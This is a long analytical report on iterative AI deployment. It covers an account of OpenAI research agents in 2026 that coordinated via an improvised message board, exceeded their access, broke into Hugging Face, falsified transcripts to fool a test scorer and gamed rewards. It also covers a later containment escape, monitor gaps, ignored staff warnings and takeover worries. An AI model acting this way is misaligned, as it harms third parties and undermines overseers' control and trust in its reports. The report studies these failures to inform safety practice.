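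The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Sectors with large gains and limited possible damage go first, and others follow as confidence grows. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This is because adopting a year earlier brings one more year of benefits, while a disaster could do damage in every later year, and faster growth makes those later years more valuable. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because the dangers differ between sectors.

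Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, regulators learn about harms from actual use of the technology. Slow adoption therefore delays discovering and responding to harms, a drawback that Acemoglu and Lensman leave out. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

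The models reach different conclusions mainly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, while Gans assumes that it comes with use. Reversibility then affects how much harm a mistake does. Both kinds of learning occur, so neither model shows that AI companies in general should move faster or slower. Researchers can test whether an AI system will help someone make a poison without releasing it, but they are unlikely to discover in a laboratory how a million teenagers will use a chatbot for company.

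A small release can often provide most of the benefits of both approaches. In the example, suppose that only use reveals the danger, the harm is irreversible, and the developer first releases the model at 1% of full scale. If the first release's benefits and harm both shrink to 1%, the plan is worth 0.1 + 90 − 0.5, or 89.6, which is nearly as good as getting the knowledge from research and far better than a full release, which is worth 50. This is the economic case for staged release, and it is strong for most bounded failures.

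The plan fails if a smaller trial does not mean less harm. If one copy of the model could cause the whole loss of 500, the plan is worth only 40.1, about the same as waiting and learning nothing. A model that hides its aims would also undermine the kinds of learning that both papers assume, because neither a year without incidents nor wider use would necessarily expose it. Waiting helps with that kind of danger only if researchers use the time to find better ways to detect it.

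## Whether developers act on the warnings they get

A failure helps a developer only if staff notice it, understand what it means and can get the work stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented test of this so far. OpenAI's models carried it out in July 2026, about six weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw agents bypass their restrictions. OpenAI later published a timeline of what its staff saw and decided.

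### From the first sighting to the break-in

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Some training tasks were impossible by mistake because they required files the models could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent responded on 12 May by leaving a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May agents were also using the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but training continued.

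The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI has not published their reasons.

A week later the agents used the shared service so heavily that it broke down. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had found it eight days earlier. The response had closed one security hole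 without dealing with agents that would look for another. One day after the restart, agents had got online again through a different weakness and set up a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they used a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and someone's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

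OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found the link to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The day before, OpenAI had published its post about the long-running model, in which it said that limited, monitored use had let it find and correct failures.

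This was a bounded failure. Both companies recovered, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. But the damage stayed limited partly because the agents were only trying to do well on a test. Agents trying to destroy data could have done far more harm with the same access.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the tests in which the incident happened. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

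This estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved them after the incident using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. Somebody would also have had to respond to an alert by stopping the test, which nobody did in response to the alert of 27 June.

OpenAI deliberately ran the hacking tests without the other safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to know the most that the models could do. When it later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A developer therefore measures a model's dangerous abilities under the conditions in which an accident is most likely, and has to rely heavily on isolation during the tests.

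CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the findings, says the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and some earned rewards for it. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software but instead broke into the original, copied it and received a high score.

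Training thus strengthened the behaviour during the weeks when staff did not act on it. A crack in a bridge usually changes little if an inspector postpones a decision for a week, but in reinforcement learning a fault that earns rewards can grow stronger while people decide whether it matters.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of their work, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

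Within four hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read about the test online and feared that its automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer in fact checked only the answer, and the effort did not raise their scores.

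Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although all the ones the investigators saw were small trials that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But people use the same kind of record to check what an agent has done, so a better version of the technique would mislead them too.

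METR and Redwood's investigation covered only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and their findings are good evidence about what the agents did. But no independent party has examined why staff let the tests continue, which matters more for iterative deployment.

### What OpenAI changed

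By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, though on 29 July it found one more version still in use. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules that require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its tests and began to reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

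The most relevant change is that staff now have 30 minutes after one of the most serious alerts to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that agents were behind the suspicious activity, but the test continued.

An invented example shows why this is a sensible default. Suppose pausing a test for a few hours costs $50,000 and an escape would cost $50 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds one in a thousand, so a conscientious engineer who is 95% sure that nothing is wrong should still pause. Without a rule, that engineer would probably hesitate, because colleagues see the cost of every unnecessary pause but not the escapes that pauses prevented.

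Anthropic learned a similar lesson from its own incidents. It paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as developers followed its safety measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its tests, much as OpenAI had done.

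### The escape in September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically but did not, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

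Detection had clearly improved since July, when OpenAI took eight days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face to notice that something was wrong. The response had improved much less, since the run continued for several times the 30 minutes the new rules allow for the most serious alerts. The harm was also much smaller, though that may be due more to what the model was trying to do than to the safeguards.

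On 25 September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one with more work on alignment. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

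The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. In one case, they used access keys they had found online to collect government data, all of it public. OpenAI found these events by reviewing old activity. Its search for earlier failures is a good sign, but the agents had been doing this for months without anyone noticing.

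Three days later, news came that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explaining that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

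This is the clearest case of OpenAI acting on a warning. The company gave up a planned product because of test results, although the model had not caused a public accident. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file, though extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. According to the model's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), it also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.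 In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

OpenAI thus held back a model that was worse than its predecessor and released one that was roughly as good. That is a reasonable minimum, but it does not keep the danger constant, because a more capable model can do more harm with the same faults. The results on testing and monitoring are more worrying because OpenAI's new precautions depend heavily on both.

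### Warnings from the staff

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face incident. In emails the newspaper had seen, they wrote that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing (also reported in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI took no additional precautions, according to the opening of the New York Times article, which the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

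OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to a Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

The employees specifically warned that monitoring was missing during tests, and OpenAI's own investigation later identified the same gap. That specificity matters because a large company receives many warnings that come to nothing, and it is easy to find somebody who predicted a disaster once it has happened. If the newspaper's account is right, the company did not need the incident to learn about the gap.

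In early October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said all three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email account. She had once needed access to it for work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it.

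In a joint letter, the three warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak up. According to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if staff believe that talking to investigators could get them fired, they may be slower to report the next warning, even if that belief is mistaken.

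A similar dispute concerns the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among other teams, but OpenAI denies this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Was it a warning shot, a missed warning or a bad test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and it has a good case. The failure was survivable, exposed a danger that could later be decisive, and led to expensive changes at more than one company. If developers had kept their models too weak to cause such an incident, they would have known less about how agents behave in large groups.

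But an account that begins in July leaves out the earlier warnings. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents in late May, on 27 June or on 5 July, and each time the company carried on or resumed within days. It largely failed to learn from these smaller failures, and changed course only after a bounded failure in which its agents harmed somebody else. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post published the same day says that they "should have".

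Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is much more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026). She considers the incident a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. In her view, it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit later models to it and interfere with the systems meant to detect them.

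Nobody can measure "halfway" to a takeover, so that part of her argument is an informed impression. Her reason for expecting fewer clear warnings is stronger. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been guarding against human investigators instead of an automatic scorer.

Others think the agents simply pursued a badly designed task. Marcus writes that they "actually do what they are programmed to do" and blames the company. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer may just be useful steps for a system trying very hard to finish its work.

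Some evidence supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had an unusually large amount of computing power to use on them. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents.

But a poorly designed task is one way misalignment comes about, rather than an alternative to it. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company, and some of the agents recognised this. One reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted its approval. Several refused to take part, so the task did not force the rest to.

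What a developer should fix depends on which of these explanations is right. If impossible tasks were the whole cause, OpenAI could remove them from its tests, but ordinary users also ask for impossible things, usually without knowing it. The escape in September is further evidence of a broader problem, because the model was trying to answer a research question and had no hacking test to pass.

### What near misses teach other organisations

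Researchers who study accidents in other industries would not have been surprised that OpenAI carried on after the early warnings. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft because time was short. One group read that the mission went well. A second read that a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. A third read that the same flaw led to the loss of the spacecraft.

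The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants treated the near miss as a success. They rated him about as highly when luck saved the spacecraft as when the mission went smoothly, and lower when the spacecraft was lost.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe storm and that driving through one carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a later summary by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that about three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%, but the people who had heard about the lucky escapes were more comfortable with it.

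The participants said they accepted the 40% figure. They minded the danger less, without concluding that the storm was less dangerous. It might have been reasonable to suspect that the stated risk was too high after hearing that the rover had survived three storms in a row, since at a 40% risk that would happen only about 22% of the time.

The effect depends on how people see the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when a description made it obvious how close they had come to harm. Airlines seem to behave the same way. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after accidents, whether their own or a competitor's, and after near misses in which the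 danger was plain. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

OpenAI's early warnings were mostly of the less obvious kind. An agent had left notes for other agents, and a shared service had broken down. Neither event looked much like the start of an attack on another company.

#### How a fault becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people stop taking such signs seriously. She used documents and interviews to reconstruct how NASA and its contractor decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart after rubber seals in its booster rockets failed to hold back hot gas, and all seven people aboard died.

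Engineers first saw damage to a seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Their design did not allow for any damage, but they analysed it, found a margin of safety and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights produced worse damage, they repeated the process and gradually accepted more damage as normal. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the contractor advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the contractor's managers overruled them.

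Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She found that people mostly followed the procedures, and that each decision seemed reasonable in the light of the previous one. She did not find that managers had knowingly broken the rules to meet a schedule. Her conclusion is troubling for iterative deployment, because NASA also had a process of small steps with a review after each one.

OpenAI's case resembles Vaughan's in some respects. Models had looked for unintended ways to earn rewards for at least a decade, and OpenAI had fixed the great majority of the cases it found. Staff who saw another one could easily have considered it routine. But the resemblance is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not explained how its staff reached the decision of 27 June. In the New York Times's account, executives cited the release date, which suggests ordinary schedule pressure. Familiarity with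 such cases and schedule pressure may both have played a part.

#### Learning more from large failures than small ones

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai offer more encouraging evidence in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They used records of orbital rocket launches worldwide since 1957 to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Failures reduced that chance more than successes did, and the benefit lasted longer. This supports the central idea of iterative deployment, that organisations can learn from failure and not just from practice.

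However, the organisations learned more from major failures than from minor ones. In October 2002, for example, a piece of foam insulation fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and struck one of its boosters without harming the mission, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, a piece of foam damaged the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts.

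Iterative deployment relies on developers learning from small failures to prevent large ones, but organisations are most inclined to dismiss small failures. OpenAI's response fits this pattern, since it made modest repairs after the outage of 5 July and stopped its most important training after the attack on Hugging Face.

The comparison with rockets is also less favourable to AI developers than it may seem, because AI failures can be harder to notice. When a rocket explodes, everybody knows it has failed, and the next launch usually waits for an investigation, whereas an AI agent that cheats successfully gets a good test score. Developers therefore need rules for treating certain kinds of behaviour as serious even when there is no visible damage. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company can sometimes act before such damage occurs.

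### Release pressure and the duty to report

A company that pauses bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm from an escaped model falls on others. Competitors may also use the time to catch up. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, but their public support for it helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Staff who want to stop a test therefore have to argue against strong commercial and political interests, often without proof that anything bad would happen.

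Compulsory reporting could change this by making warnings harder to ignore and letting other developers learn from them, but the main American laws would cover few incidents of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report.

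California's law also covers some smaller events. A developer must report any loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and there is no sign that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. The agents tried to falsify records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer. They did this during a test, though the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. It is therefore unclear whether such rules required OpenAI to report its most serious incident so far to the state.

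Thresholds of this kind make sense for deciding when a government should treat something as an emergency. They are poorly suited to learning because they depend on the harm an incident did rather than the harm it could have done. American aviation rules take potential harm into account for some events. An airline must report a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls even if the aircraft lands safely and no one is hurt.

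European law has a different gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once they place a model on the market. OpenAI never did this with the research model mainly responsible for the breach, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. The reporting duties might still cover the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was releasing that month. But METR and Redwood attributed only about 5% of the activity to that model, so a report limited to it would leave out most of what happened. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, when companies may be running their most capable models.

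American officials have opened investigations instead. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that would force companies to publish what their engineers asked of the agents and what the agents did. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't fully judge how much the task itself was to blame.

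OpenAI has disclosed much that no law clearly required and has set up a system for publishing reports of misalignment. But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to disclose. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. If the authorities had known in June, they could have checked this themselves, and other organisations would have had a warning several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

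## Whether society adapts before the next release

Besides teaching developers, iterative deployment is supposed to give everyone else time to adjust. OpenAI argues that norms, working habits, laws and defences develop as people use AI, and that nobody can prepare them in the abstract. Teachers, for example, can hardly write a sensible rule about AI-written homework before they have seen any. If a company kept its models in the laboratory for five years and then released the best one, people would have to adjust all at once, with much more at stake.

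Societies have often adapted to technologies this way, though seldom quickly. Britain began requiring new drivers to pass a test in 1935, about 40 years after cars arrived there. By then, more than 7,000 people a year were dying on its roads. So even if OpenAI is right that people learn by using AI, they have to learn fast enough to be ready for the next system.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time society has to adapt an "adaptation buffer". It runs from when a capability first appears in the best models until it is widely available, including to criminals and terrorists.

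The buffer exists because the best model costs more to train every year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner therefore thinks governments cannot indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading. If they tried, they would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people, with less and less success. She would rather they use the buffer to prepare.

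For hacking, that could mean teaching power and water companies what to expect, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Many of these measures do not involve AI. She says she is no expert in either field and offers them as sketches.

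People can lengthen a buffer by delaying open-weight releases, or by recognising earlier that a capability is coming. A new technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking would shorten it, possibly to nothing. The buffer may also be too short because some defences take a very long time to build. Toner is not optimistic about how the world would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval.

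### How much time defenders get

An open-weight release permanently ends the buffer, so the lag between open and closed models is a fair measure of how long the buffer lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

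The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the two figures do not show that the lag grew over the summer.

These lags describe existing models, and AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If a lag of six to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" on 1 September, hospitals and water companies would have until about March or April 2027 to prepare for a downloadable equivalent.

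Defenders have been using the time. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious software flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a published fix protects only the people who install it. The median company took 43 days to patch a critical flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Researchers at one security firm saw an attacker build a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in) nine hours after the flaw became public.

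A fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows them what was wrong. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which turned eight of them into working exploits. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had done the same for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The buffer has therefore already run out for this ability.

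### Three responses compared with the pace of releases

Developers leave much less time between releases than most institutions need to adapt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released six models from GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, to GPT-5.5, on 23 April 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 4 to 14 weeks and averaged 7.4 weeks.

| Case | Warning | Response | Time taken | OpenAI releases in that time, at one every 7.4 weeks |
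|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in PHP | Alarm over AI-assisted findings, August 2026 | Public patch, 21 October 2026 | About 2 months | About 1 |
| "Nudification" apps | Grok scandal, January 2026 | EU ban applies, 2 December 2026 | 11 months | About 6 |
| AI in schools | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bans in New York and Los Angeles, September 2026 | 3 years 10 months | About 27 |

The last column is only a rough measure, because many releases bring no new danger and OpenAI released models less often in 2023 than in 2026.

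#### Software defence

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 found one of two critical flaws in it, but PHP's developers knew of no way at the time to use the flaw to take over a server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that they argued over the fix because every option might break existing software, and that the work stalled repeatedly.

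In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits for PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced the patches on 21 October, after the biggest web hosts had received them privately. Two years of theoretical concern had not led to a fix, but a demonstrated attack led to one in about two months. This is good evidence for OpenAI's view that people respond to what AI can do and tend to put off preparing for what it might do.

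*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but the lead was small. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. The attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, and if they found them, nobody knows when.

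Whittaker (2026) reviewed the episode on 30 October in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. He had expected a wave of mass attacks, but none had followed. He credited this partly to the secrecy before the patch and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and he noted that many servers were still unpatched. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

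The case shows adaptation after a long delay. The PHP Foundation called the two lost years "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The foundation's director told Reuters that it had one full-time staff member. AI can multiply the number of flaws people report to such an organisation far faster than the organisation can hire anyone to fix them.

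#### Law

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. One, DeepNude, attracted wide attention in June 2019. Pressure for a European ban came much later, around the start of 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real women and some children.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Eleven months from scandal to application is fast for the EU. Legislators managed it partly by adding the ban to an amendment of the AI Act that was already under negotiation. The same amendment gave companies more time to address harms that are harder to see. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027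 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The response came more than seven years after DeepNude. Legislators already knew what such software could do before the Grok scandal. The scandal added political pressure, but only after the women and children in the pictures had been harmed. If institutions act only after a harm has become a scandal, gradual release will help them adapt only to harms that are bad enough to cause a scandal and mild enough for society to survive.

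#### Schools

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. New York had previously blocked ChatGPT in its schools in January 2023 and lifted the block that May.

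A ban can be a sensible adjustment if a district uses the time to find out what works. But little is known after nearly four years of mass use. A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, of which only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect (covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

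Research on AI in schools is the clearest case of evidence lagging behind releases. A trial that follows pupils through one school year lasts about 40 weeks, long enough for OpenAI to replace its model five times at one release every seven weeks. But some results should still apply to later models. The difference in effect between explaining a problem to pupils and solving it for them depends on how children learn, which new releases do not change. Schools might therefore adapt better if researchers studied ways of using AI rather than particular products, and if districts ran proper trials alongside their bans.

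### Harms that give practice and harms that do not

Exposure helps most when a harm is frequent, people can tell that it has happened, and they can recover from it. With online fraud, for example, a bank sees thousands of attempts a week, learns within days which ones succeeded, and can change its checks before most customers lose anything. A teacher who suspects that an essay came from a chatbot can ask the pupil to explain it and set the next assignment differently.

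Even this kind of practice can go out of date. People learned to spot AI pictures by looking for hands with too many fingers, but image generators have since become better at drawing hands. Anyone still relying on that trick is worse off than someone who never trusted pictures of strangers.

People become less careful about some harms the more often they encounter them. In their study of how society could adapt to advanced AI, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which is different from being used to something. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every evening gets used to it, but may find it harder to notice that he has stopped calling his friends. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments showed that near misses also make people less careful.

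Exposure gives no useful practice for the worst harms. A city has to prepare for engineered pandemics in advance, because it cannot get better at surviving them by having a few small ones. OpenAI's own charity, the OpenAI Foundation, accepts this. In its *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argues that society's ability to harness AI should grow as fast as the technology's capabilities. The foundation describes work on protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and it also expects to help organisations that cannot afford to secure their own computers. This programme is sensible, but it would be unnecessary if using AI were enough on its own to prepare people.

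Toner limits her own proposal in a similar way. She regards the buffer as a variation on how people have always coped when new technologies gave criminals more powerful tools. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect people against an AI takeover, because they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Test subjects who never agreed

In 2023 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected to adapting to AI by living with it. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, he asks readers to imagine a drug company announcing that gradual iterative deployment is the best way to deal with its new drug's known safety problems, which nobody would accept. The company has to test the drug on informed volunteers and show that it is safe and effective before selling it, and Mizrahi wants the same burden of proof for AI.

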